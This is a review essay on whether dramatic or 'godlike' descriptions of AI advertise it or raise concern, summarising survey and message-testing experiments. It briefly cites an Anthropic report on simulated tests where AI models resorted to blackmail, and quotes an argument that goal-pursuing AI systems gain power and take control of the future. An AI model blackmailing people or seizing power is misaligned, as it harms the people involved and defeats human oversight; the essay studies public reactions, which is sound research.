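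People thought "artificial intelligence" was more competent than an algorithm, an automated system or a statistical model, and about as competent as a computer. They also attributed more human characteristics to it than to most of the other terms, and thought it was harder to control than a computer or a robot. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived competence and 14% of the variation in perceived control. These effects are sizeable for a change of one or two words, though people had no other information to judge by.

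The same participants then judged how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a person, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The label made no detectable difference to these ratings. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison led people to lump all the terms together as "not a human". If so, "godlike" might add little to a warning that already describes the AI as better than the best scientists in every field, and more to one that doesn't otherwise describe its abilities, though this is a guess that would be easy to test.

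In the second experiment, 622 people read about a decision at work. Either a system assigned a factory worker called Chris to check a machine part, or it evaluated Chris's performance in a call centre from recordings of his calls. Only the name of the decision-maker changed, and for some people it was a human manager. People trusted the decision less and considered it less fair when "artificial intelligence" made it than when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" did. But the effect depended on the task. The statistical model got the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work. The terms made no difference on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

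So the more capable-sounding label did not increase trust. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants also consistently preferred the plainer word, "algorithm", to "chatbot". Both results are a reason to doubt that the US government will improve AI's image by renaming it "Super Intelligence". But the step from "algorithm" to "artificial intelligence" is small compared with the step to "godlike", and Langer and colleagues did their research before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people.

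### Awe and the look of magic

The best evidence that AI's mystique attracts people comes from Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. They define AI literacy as what someone actually knows about AI, usually measured with a multiple-choice test, and receptivity as openness to using it. They found that people with lower literacy tend to be more receptive, although most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at a large European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

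Tully and colleagues found that, across 27 countries, people were less receptive to AI where AI skills were higher. If one country's skills score was twice another's, its receptivity rate was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 points after adjusting for differences in health, education and income. Individuals who scored lower on an AI literacy test also reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

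Their explanation is that AI looks like magic to people who don't know how it works. When a program tells a good joke, someone with little knowledge of AI may conclude that it has a sense of humour and be amazed, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed.

They tested this on 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population. Participants took a 25-question test and rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" and "Artificial intelligence seems supernatural". They also said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, including inventing a recipe and planning a date. On seven-point scales, participants with ten fewer correct answers on average rated AI 0.9 points more magical and leaned 1 point further towards having an AI do the tasks.

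Each correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.10 in preference for AI. Seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of that drop, so most of it must have another source in this sample.

Another study, of 1,000 people, added measures of awe, fear and perceived capability. The table shows how somebody with five fewer correct answers out of 17 would differ on average, again on seven-point scales.

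| What people rated | Example | Difference for five fewer correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Receptivity | AI products make my life easier | +0.20 |
| Magic | AI seems supernatural | +0.65 |
| Awe | I am witness to something grand | +0.70 |
| Capability | AI can drive a car or compose a song | −0.35 |
| Fear | AI will turn against humans | +0.45 |

The last two rows show that people who knew less about AI, and were more open to using it, also thought it was less capable and feared it more. This doesn't fit the argument that warnings advertise AI, which assumes that people want AI because they believe it is powerful. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger, and they conclude that these people are open to AI in spite of their fear.

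One of the four receptivity questions may have exaggerated the overlap between fear and openness. Participants were asked whether AI products would profoundly change their daily life in the next three to five years, and a frightened person could readily agree. The other three questions were whether AI makes life easier, whether it has more benefits than drawbacks, and whether the person trusts companies that use it. Answers to all four tended to be correlated, so the daily-life question probably doesn't explain the whole result.

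The type of task also matters. In a further study, 1,006 people considered either tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as humour or emotion, or tasks that need only qualities people think machines share, such as logic. As before, less knowledgeable people preferred AI for the first kind of task, but for the second kind they were less keen on AI than knowledgeable people were. On this account, many people wouldn't find a machine magical for calculating a million times faster than any human, but they might find a chatbot magical for comforting a grieving widow, even though only the first ability is superhuman.

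Tully and colleagues did not test whether describing AI differently changes how people respond to it. They also did not randomly assign people to know more or less about AI, so people with little knowledge may differ from the rest in ways that the tests did not detect. The paper still advises companies to stress the magic of their products, and the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) suggests that doing so can encourage adoption but may lead consumers to overestimate the technology. The advice is plausible, but it assumes that a slogan about magic would have the same effect as a person's own sense of wonder. Tully and colleagues also submitted the paper in May 2024, and writing an email with a chatbot presumably feels less magical now.

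### Machines that outdo people

Claims that machines outperform humans can also put people off. In 2016 Kumar Yogeeswaran and colleagues showed people a video of either an android that looked almost exactly like a person or a humanoid robot that had a roughly human shape but was clearly a machine. Some viewers were also told that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at mental and physical tasks. Among these viewers, the android seemed more threatening than the humanoid, and those who saw it were less supportive of robotics research. Among viewers who heard nothing about the robots' abilities, the two seemed about equally threatening.

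Yogeeswaran's group distinguished realistic threats, which are to people's jobs, resources or safety, from identity threats, which are to their sense that humans are special. Even a harmless robot could pose an identity threat, for example by writing better poems than people do.

Yogeeswaran's experiment suggests that a claim of superiority is more disturbing when the machine also resembles a person. A written warning can create that resemblance by describing AI as having human feelings. For example, adding "and resents taking orders" to "AI that outperforms every scientist" gives the AI a humanlike mind as well as superior ability. "Godlike" could suggest both or only superior ability. Applying the result to wording is an inference, because the participants saw moving robots and read no warning about catastrophe.

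Messages can change how human an AI seems, but only modestly. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 Americans without specialist knowledge to watch a video of under five minutes or no video. The videos presented chatbots' underlying models as machines that predict the next word, as useful tools or as companions. Participants then rated 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups combined, so even people who had just heard that a chatbot could be a friend gave it low ratings for mental capacity.

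A second experiment with 604 people reproduced this effect. Participants also answered factual questions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. The videos didn't change how much they relied on it overall, but people who had watched the machine video relied on it less when its answers were inconsistent. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also study humanlike language, rather than language about AI's power, in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*.

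People can also protect their sense of being special by changing their idea of what makes them human. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having emotions, culture or a sense of humour, as more essential to being human. People think machines lack these attributes but share the human abilities of logic and computation.

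A reader who defends herself like this can accept every capability claim in a warning and still feel that the machine is inferior in the way that matters. She might agree that AI will reason better than everybody but reply that it will never love anyone. Her reply doesn't address the danger, because a system doesn't need feelings to design a pathogen or seize a power grid. This defence may be uncommon, since few of the people who disagreed with the extinction statement in the Rethink Priorities survey gave a reason like it. Santoro and Monin measured what people consider essential to humanity, but no one has tested whether those beliefs change how people respond to a warning.

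To avoid the problem, a communicator could say outright that the danger doesn't depend on the AI having feelings. Calling AI "godlike" may make this harder, because it leads readers to think about what kind of being the AI is rather than what it could do.

### Gods, blessings and particles

Some people use religious language about computers without prompting from campaigners. In a 2020 article, the anthropologist Beth Singler examined tweets containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm", which people use when, for example, a platform shows their post to a large audience or offers them good gig work. Singler treats the phrase as a sign of implicitly religious thinking about AI. Many of these people are surely half joking, and what they describe is closer to luck than to omnipotence. But the tweets show that comparing software to a god can express gratitude as easily as dread. They don't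 show whether such language persuades anyone, since nobody compared these people with similar people who used secular words.

In experiments published in 2023, Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright found that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to accept recommendations from an AI. They proposed that thoughts of God make people feel small and fallible, and therefore less attached to human judgement. If the word "godlike" makes readers think of God, a warning that uses it might make them slightly more willing to defer to AI.

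That inference is weak for several reasons. Karataş and Cutright's participants thought about God, but nobody told them that AI was a god. A religious reader might find the comparison blasphemous and trust AI less. The recommendations were also for ordinary decisions, and accepting an AI's choice of film does not imply a willingness to be governed by one. More generally, caution is sensible because other researchers have failed to reproduce many experiments based on brief reminders of this kind.

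Russell Johnson's commentary for Religion News Service explains how a frightening god could attract people. Some believers find predictions of the end of the world reassuring, he argues, because they are on the side of the god who can bring it about. Builders of AI might feel the same about a machine that could destroy everyone. Johnson also describes Arthur C. Clarke's story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which the telephone network becomes conscious and humanity dies out. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, later credited the story with inspiring him. The warning encouraged a builder in this case, but he built something quite different from Clarke's conscious network, and we don't hear about readers who chose other work because of the story.

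Physics offers a comparison in which no one was selling a product. The ITIF, a technology policy think tank, likens "God-like AI" to the "God particle" in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023). A popular 1993 book gave the Higgs boson that name, and nearly every article on the subject repeated it. The Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator that found the particle, became the "God machine", and some people worried that it would create a black hole and destroy the earth. ITIF considers the nickname unfortunate. But the black hole was a claim about how severe the harm would be, and it would have frightened people whatever the machine was called. The divine label may have made the machine more famous without making it more trusted or more feared.

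### Whether deifying AI sells it

A grand description of AI works as advertising only if it makes AI seem more impressive and this makes people keener to use or fund it, by enough to outweigh any fear it causes. Langer and colleagues provide some support for the first condition, since they found that a label can make a system seem more competent. But their research counts against the second, because people trusted a system less under the more impressive label than when it was called an "algorithm". Viewers in Yogeeswaran's study were less supportive of research when a superior robot also looked human. Tully and colleagues did find that awe is associated with openness to AI, but they found this in a group that thought AI less capable, and they didn't test any wording.

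The evidence modestly supports the idea that an air of mystery helps sell AI, but there is very little support for the idea that warnings about its power do. A company that presents its chatbot as a wonder probably sells more to people who know little about the technology. A campaigner who calls AI godlike and then explains how it could kill everyone also gives people a strong reason to fear it, and no study described here has measured the net effect on whether people want to use AI.

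Bender and Hanna could fairly reply that these studies asked consumers, while their accusation is about attracting investors. Unlike someone deciding whether to let an AI plan her date, an investor deciding whether to put a billion dollars into a laboratory thinks about how much of the economy its product might take over, and "godlike" suggests the share could be large. None of these studies recruited investors, and surveys of ordinary internet users can't settle what persuades them.

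Sales are also a poor measure of whether a warning has failed, because people can fear AI and still be open to using it. Many people drive every day and support speed limits. Similarly, someone could read a warning about godlike AI, use a chatbot, and then sign a petition for a pause. A researcher would conclude that the warning had advertised AI if they measured only chatbot use, or that it had worked if they measured only signatures.

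## Experiments on whether dramatic AI warnings raise concern or backfire

In most experiments, people are more worried on average after reading a dramatic AI warning, though the increase is usually small. Most of the texts also change several features of a warning at once, so it is hard to tell whether describing AI as superhuman contributed to the increase.

There was little early evidence. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested a one-sentence warning on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. A control group read only a definition of AI, while another group also read that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 with the warning and 2.50 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support was lowest (2.22) when the warning came with pictures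 of Skynet and Ultron, two murderous film AIs, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reminders of films made people treat a warning as fiction. But each average comes from only about 120 people, because the study tested 16 combinations of text and picture.

In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis showed 500 American and Dutch adults longer material, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, so the material may not have caused all of the rise.

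### Telling people that AI will surpass them

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, came closest to testing a capability claim on its own. In a pilot study, they randomly assigned 331 British adults to read one of two accounts of what experts expect. One group read that AI was likely to become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human". The other read that AI could never become smart in the way people are, and that chatbots only repeated words without understanding them. Neither text mentioned any harm. Participants then rated near-future AI on seven-point scales.

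| Rating (1–7) | Read that AI will never match people | Read that AI will surpass people | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 4.21 | 6.13 | 1.47 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 | 0.70 |
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 | 0.40 |

People who read that AI would surpass them thought it was more dangerous, even though the text contained no warning. This supports Soares's view that people can take a plain statement about superhuman AI seriously. They also thought AI was more trustworthy, which is roughly what Bender and Hanna would predict, but this effect was smaller than the effect on perceived danger.

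The study had no neutral group, so the first text may have alarmed people or the second may have calmed them. Myers and Everett were studying whether people expect clever machines to be good, not how people respond to warnings.

Their later experiments suggest that the balance between fear and trust depends on what the AI does. In one, 374 people read about a fictional AI system called OmegaAI. Some read that it had identified a promising vaccine within minutes, and others that its answers made almost no biological sense. People trusted the successful version far more (4.63 versus 3.10) and may have thought it slightly less dangerous (4.07 versus 4.39).

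In another experiment, 185 people rated OmegaAI, read that a breakthrough meant it was "rapidly becoming super intelligent", and rated it again. Perceived danger rose from 4.06 to 4.89, and trust fell from 3.82 to 3.64. A comparison group read instead that OmegaAI had become much more moral. Their danger ratings did not change, so the rise was not simply a result of asking twice.

When Myers and Everett repeated this with an OmegaAI that started out no better than ChatGPT and often worse, perceived danger rose by about as much, but trust also rose, from 2.96 to 3.37. People may trust a machine more when it stops making mistakes and fear it more when it surpasses human abilities. Readers told only that AI will be superhuman could therefore react either way, so a writer who wants to warn them also has to say what could go wrong.

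### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics including Bender and Hanna argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 participants recruited through the survey site Prolific. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

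Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

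Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would probably have looked significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold (69 × 0.05), so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more likely to cause existential harm, or more capable of it. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, though after the adjustment this increase could be due to chance. The increases in the third experiment were about 6% of the five-point scale's range and 3% of the ten-point scale's.

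The question was also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so someone who thought AI could end humanity but wouldn't had no clear way to answer. Hoes and Gilardi came to doubt the question too, and in the later experiments they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

If existential headlines distract people, ratings of immediate harms should fall. The table shows how these ratings differed from those of the control group.

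| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will or could cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the estimate of −0.42 looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true effect could be a fall of 0.2 points but probably not one of 0.4. Of the six estimates, only the +0.18, an increase in concern, was clearly significant after the adjustment.

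Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, but rated the impact of both about the same. This is strange, because human extinction would be worse than any amount of biased hiring. Some people may have given a high score to anything serious, or answered without really picturing extinction.

Freire and colleagues think the experiments are evidence against the idea that long-term risks distract individual readers from present ones, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

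Participants in the second experiment also reported how powerful they thought AI was. Their answers would help test the claim that warnings advertise the technology, but the published article evaluates only the distraction hypothesis.

### Humanlike wording and the Doomsday packet

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. 815 Americans with no background in computer science answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it.

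Hou and colleagues edited published articles about language models, the systems behind chatbots, into humanlike and plain versions. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read these articles, and others read humanlike or plain articles about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products.

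The humanlike wording made no detectable difference. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI and on its impact on society, and were inconclusive on the other. All four packets were neutral explanations, so humanlike language might still matter in a warning that describes a machine as resenting its makers.

To check whether any wording could change people's minds about AI in one sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet that they expected to have an effect. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The final sample included 97 people who read the packet.

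These readers' average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which here show how many times more likely the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. The Bayes factor was 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for AI's effect on society. Opinions on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed.

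After reading the Doomsday packet, people agreed slightly less that humans may lose control of AI (3.07, down from 3.21), but this is weak evidence of backfire because Hou and colleagues used different statements in the two surveys. Participants first judged fairly mild claims, for example that people may rely too much on AI for important decisions, and after reading they judged more extreme ones, for example that humans may no longer be able to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among Doomsday readers.

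Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the readers of the four neutral packets gives a clearer picture:

| Change after reading (five-point scales) | Doomsday packet | Average of the neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.19 | −0.51 |
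| Humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.54 | +0.40 |

In this comparison, the packet increased concern about losing control. The 0.40 figure is rough because half of the comparison group read about film and shopping recommendations. The difference is about 0.2 when the comparison group includes only those who read about language models.

The Doomsday packet can't show which kind of warning works because it combines several. One excerpt makes a grand claim about capability, suggesting that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, but the packet also includes real incidents, a famous scientist's regrets and machines that seem to have motives. Hou and colleagues also report that people who read the packet later described a chatbot in more humanlike terms, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, and they treat anything below 3 as inconclusive.

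### Everyday risks and individual victims

In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested an alarming message about AI that did not mention extinction. They gave Americans one of two versions of a mock news article of about 400 words. One version described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. The other described risks in the same areas, including that students might no longer learn to write. The analysis covered 829 readers of the first version, 877 of the second, and a control group of 1,330 who read only a short definition of AI.

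On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas and on quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by 0.40. The article about risks reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points, and the article about benefits increased it by 0.24. The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but it made people slightly less confident in science's ability to solve problems, which AI safety campaigners might not want.

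These effects are much larger than the effect of Bingaman and colleagues' single sentence. An article has more room to persuade, and this one described harms that readers could picture at their own workplace or their child's school. People had also heard far more about AI by 2024, so it is hard to say how much the writing mattered.

Tabi Ward tested concrete detail more directly in an honours project with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. For each topic, one version followed an individual victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after both versions, but more after the one about an individual.

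Readers also found those stories more vivid, and Ward attributes the extra concern to that vividness. Ward randomised which stories people read but not how vivid they found them, so this explanation is less certain than the increase in concern itself.

The most compelling story followed the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others described the kinds of events that had appeared in the news. So people can find a danger vivid before it has happened, although Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that familiarity helps, since people already know what poison does. Nobody in Ward's experiment read about extinction or a superhuman machine, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence that telling the story of human extinction through one family would work.

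### When people also hear the other side

Most of these participants read a warning that nobody contradicted, but outside an experiment they would often hear objections too. In a survey that it calls small and scrappy, the research group AI Impacts found by accident how much those objections might matter.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read an argument that AI is dangerous and gave their estimate again. The arguments came from the group's own list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of them runs as follows:

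1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. They won't work out how to give these systems goals that are compatible with human welfare.
3. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AIs will therefore control the future, and take it in directions that are bad for people.

In the first round, AI Impacts presented each argument with counterarguments, such as that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose on balance.

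In the main round of 500 people, 100 (20%) raised their estimate and 75 (15%) lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If each change was equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

The first round, whose participants had read reasons for and against, suggests that an experiment with one-sided texts can overstate how much a warning achieves in public debate. It doesn't show that warnings backfire, because some participants may have found the reasons against more convincing.

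The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons marked "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low number seem normal. So a researcher who uses a slider may count more people as persuaded, and more as having moved the wrong way, even if their beliefs are no different.

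AI Impacts included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their risk estimates, so the estimates made somewhat more sense than the ratings.

Arguments about familiar human problems getting out of hand, such as catastrophic tools and the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a second species or about human inferiority, which are closer to grandiose descriptions of AI, raised them less. Only about 45 people read each argument, so this order could easily change in another survey.

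The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post suggested that this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, while participants had started at 24% on average. It is not a defensive reaction for people to lower their estimates after learning that experts are less worried than they are. Campaigners who quote a figure like this to convince people that the danger is real may reduce concern among those who were already more worried than the experts.

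Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that heard a much longer warning and replies to objections. At Harvard in March 2026, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

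About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The medians exaggerate the change because they are midpoints of the wide bands people chose from, such as 40–60%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

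These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% agreed at least somewhat that the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. There was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to sound more worried after hearing Soares speak. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and this group would include anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them. Soares also had an interest in the result because he gave the talk and was one of the two people who wrote up the study.

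The talk seemed to affect newcomers most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone who had just changed her mind might have decided she had known very little before.

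Counterarguments may have done less damage at Harvard because Soares could answer them, while readers in AI Impacts' first round saw objections with no response. But this is uncertain because the two groups differed in many other ways. The Harvard audience was willing and listened for an hour, while the survey participants read a few lines.

### People who would have stopped reading

Most participants in these studies were paid to read the texts. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. Such rules are sensible for measuring how a text affects people who read it, but campaigners also need to know whether people will choose to read it.

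The 30-second rule may have distorted the comparison too, because the control group had no article to skip. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, about a third of those given an article dropped out. The people who remained may have been more patient than the control group, or more interested in AI.

Experiments that make everyone read an article can misjudge its effect on people who choose what to read. Suppose 1,000 people see a headline about extinction, 40 read the article, and their concern rises by 0.5 points on average. Another 1,000 see a headline about chatbots and homework, 150 read the article, and their concern rises by 0.2 points on average. The extinction article would raise concern more if everyone had to read it, but among people browsing the news it would produce less concern in total (40 × 0.5 = 20 points, against 150 × 0.2 = 30). Such experiments could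 also underestimate dramatic language. If "God-like" was the reason so many people opened Hogarth's essay, an experiment with compulsory reading would miss the phrase's main advantage.

Compulsory reading makes Trippenbach and colleagues' argument particularly hard to test. They expect people to push away thoughts of death, and the easiest way to do that is to stop reading, but a participant who stops loses her fee or gets excluded. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that people who take in a dramatic warning don't usually reject it, but much weaker evidence that most people take it in. But having to read an article she would otherwise have closed might annoy a participant, so an experiment could also produce more backfire than the same article would in a newspaper.

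This problem affects Hoes and Gilardi's headlines less, because people often see headlines without choosing to. However, few people see five in a row about the same danger.

A researcher could measure the difference by first asking participants whether they would rather read about AI risk or sport, then randomly assigning them an article. The AI article's effect on people who prefer it is roughly what a newspaper could expect from its readers, while its effect on people who prefer sport is closer to that of an advertisement during a football match. A warning that worried the first group but irritated the second might work well as a magazine article and very badly as an advertisement.

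### What each study changed

Only the first study in the table changed a capability claim without also changing the harm.

| Study | What differed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and Everett, first pilot | Capability | A text denying that AI will match people | Increase in perceived danger, and in trust |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Severity | A definition of AI | No detectable effect on support for AI |
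| Existential Risk Observatory | Capability and severity | The same people beforehand | Increase |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Mainly severity | No headlines | Small increase for existential risks, no consistent effect for immediate ones |
| Hou and colleagues, main groups | Mind | The same articles in plain language | No detectable effect |
| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | Capability, severity, vividness and mind | The same people beforehand | Increase |
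| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Severity of everyday harms | A definition of AI | Increase |
| Ward | Vividness | Statistics about the same risk | Larger increase with an individual victim |
| AI Impacts, warnings alone | Mainly capability and severity | The same people beforehand | Slight increase, possibly chance |
| AI Impacts, with counterarguments | The same, plus objections | The same people beforehand | Decrease, but no control group to establish backfire |
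| Kestin and Soares | Capability and severity | The same people beforehand | Increase in a self-selected audience |

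## Whether extreme warnings move people to act or to rank AI higher

Someone who becomes more worried about AI may still not sign a petition or write to anyone, and may vote based on other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues object to extinction warnings mainly because they think the warnings worry people without moving them to act. In their October 2025 message test, existential risk ranked last of six themes. But the test measured which messages people preferred, not what they did, and a survey from the same month found that most Americans wanted limits on superhuman AI.

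### The October 2025 message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

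Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and all three on that theme had similar scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall.

Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The youngest group was a small part of the sample, so its result may be partly due to chance. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to messages about inequality, while messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

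Trippenbach and colleagues compared the messages by theme and by tactic, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, but not by how powerful the AI sounded. We therefore can't tell from the low score whether people were put off by the idea of a superhuman machine, the idea of extinction or three particular sentences.

The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Each theme had only three messages, so an unlucky choice of words could have lowered the existential risk theme's score too.

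### How the scoring works

The method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

If people see a message 100 times and choose it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, it scores (40 − 15) ÷ 100, or +0.25. If they chose at random among four messages, they would pick it as best and as worst about 25 times each, for a score of about zero. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so the ranking of the 18 messages is probably fairly reliable.

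MaxDiff is useful because people who rate messages one at a time often give high marks to all of them. However, every MaxDiff question produces exactly one best and one worst answer, so the scores must average zero, and some will be negative even if every message is persuasive.

The test had no control group, so it can't show that any message backfired. Suppose four messages would raise a woman's chance of signing a petition by 9, 8, 7 and 6 percentage points. If she judges them accurately, she will choose the last as worst whenever she sees the four together, and it will score −1 even though it would have made her more likely to sign. The results give campaigners with room for only one theme a reason to prefer jobs to extinction, but they don't support the paper's suggestion that a movement built around catastrophe could be counterproductive.

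### From choosing a message to acting on it

Choosing a message takes a few seconds and doesn't commit anyone to anything. People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In AI Impacts' survey, participants rated a dummy argument about music as one of the most compelling, but it raised their estimates of the risk only a little.

In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs could be the subject people most want to hear about, and few might still write to politicians about it.

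An average score also hides the small minority who act. If 600 people in 1,000 prefer a message about jobs but only 10 of them sign a petition, that message gets fewer signatures than one about extinction that 50 people prefer and 20 sign for. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that some people matter more to a campaign than others. Using a separate survey in five countries, they identified a group they call World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people who vote, sign petitions and worry about the wider world. Of this group, 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war. They might respond well to a message that does badly with the general public.

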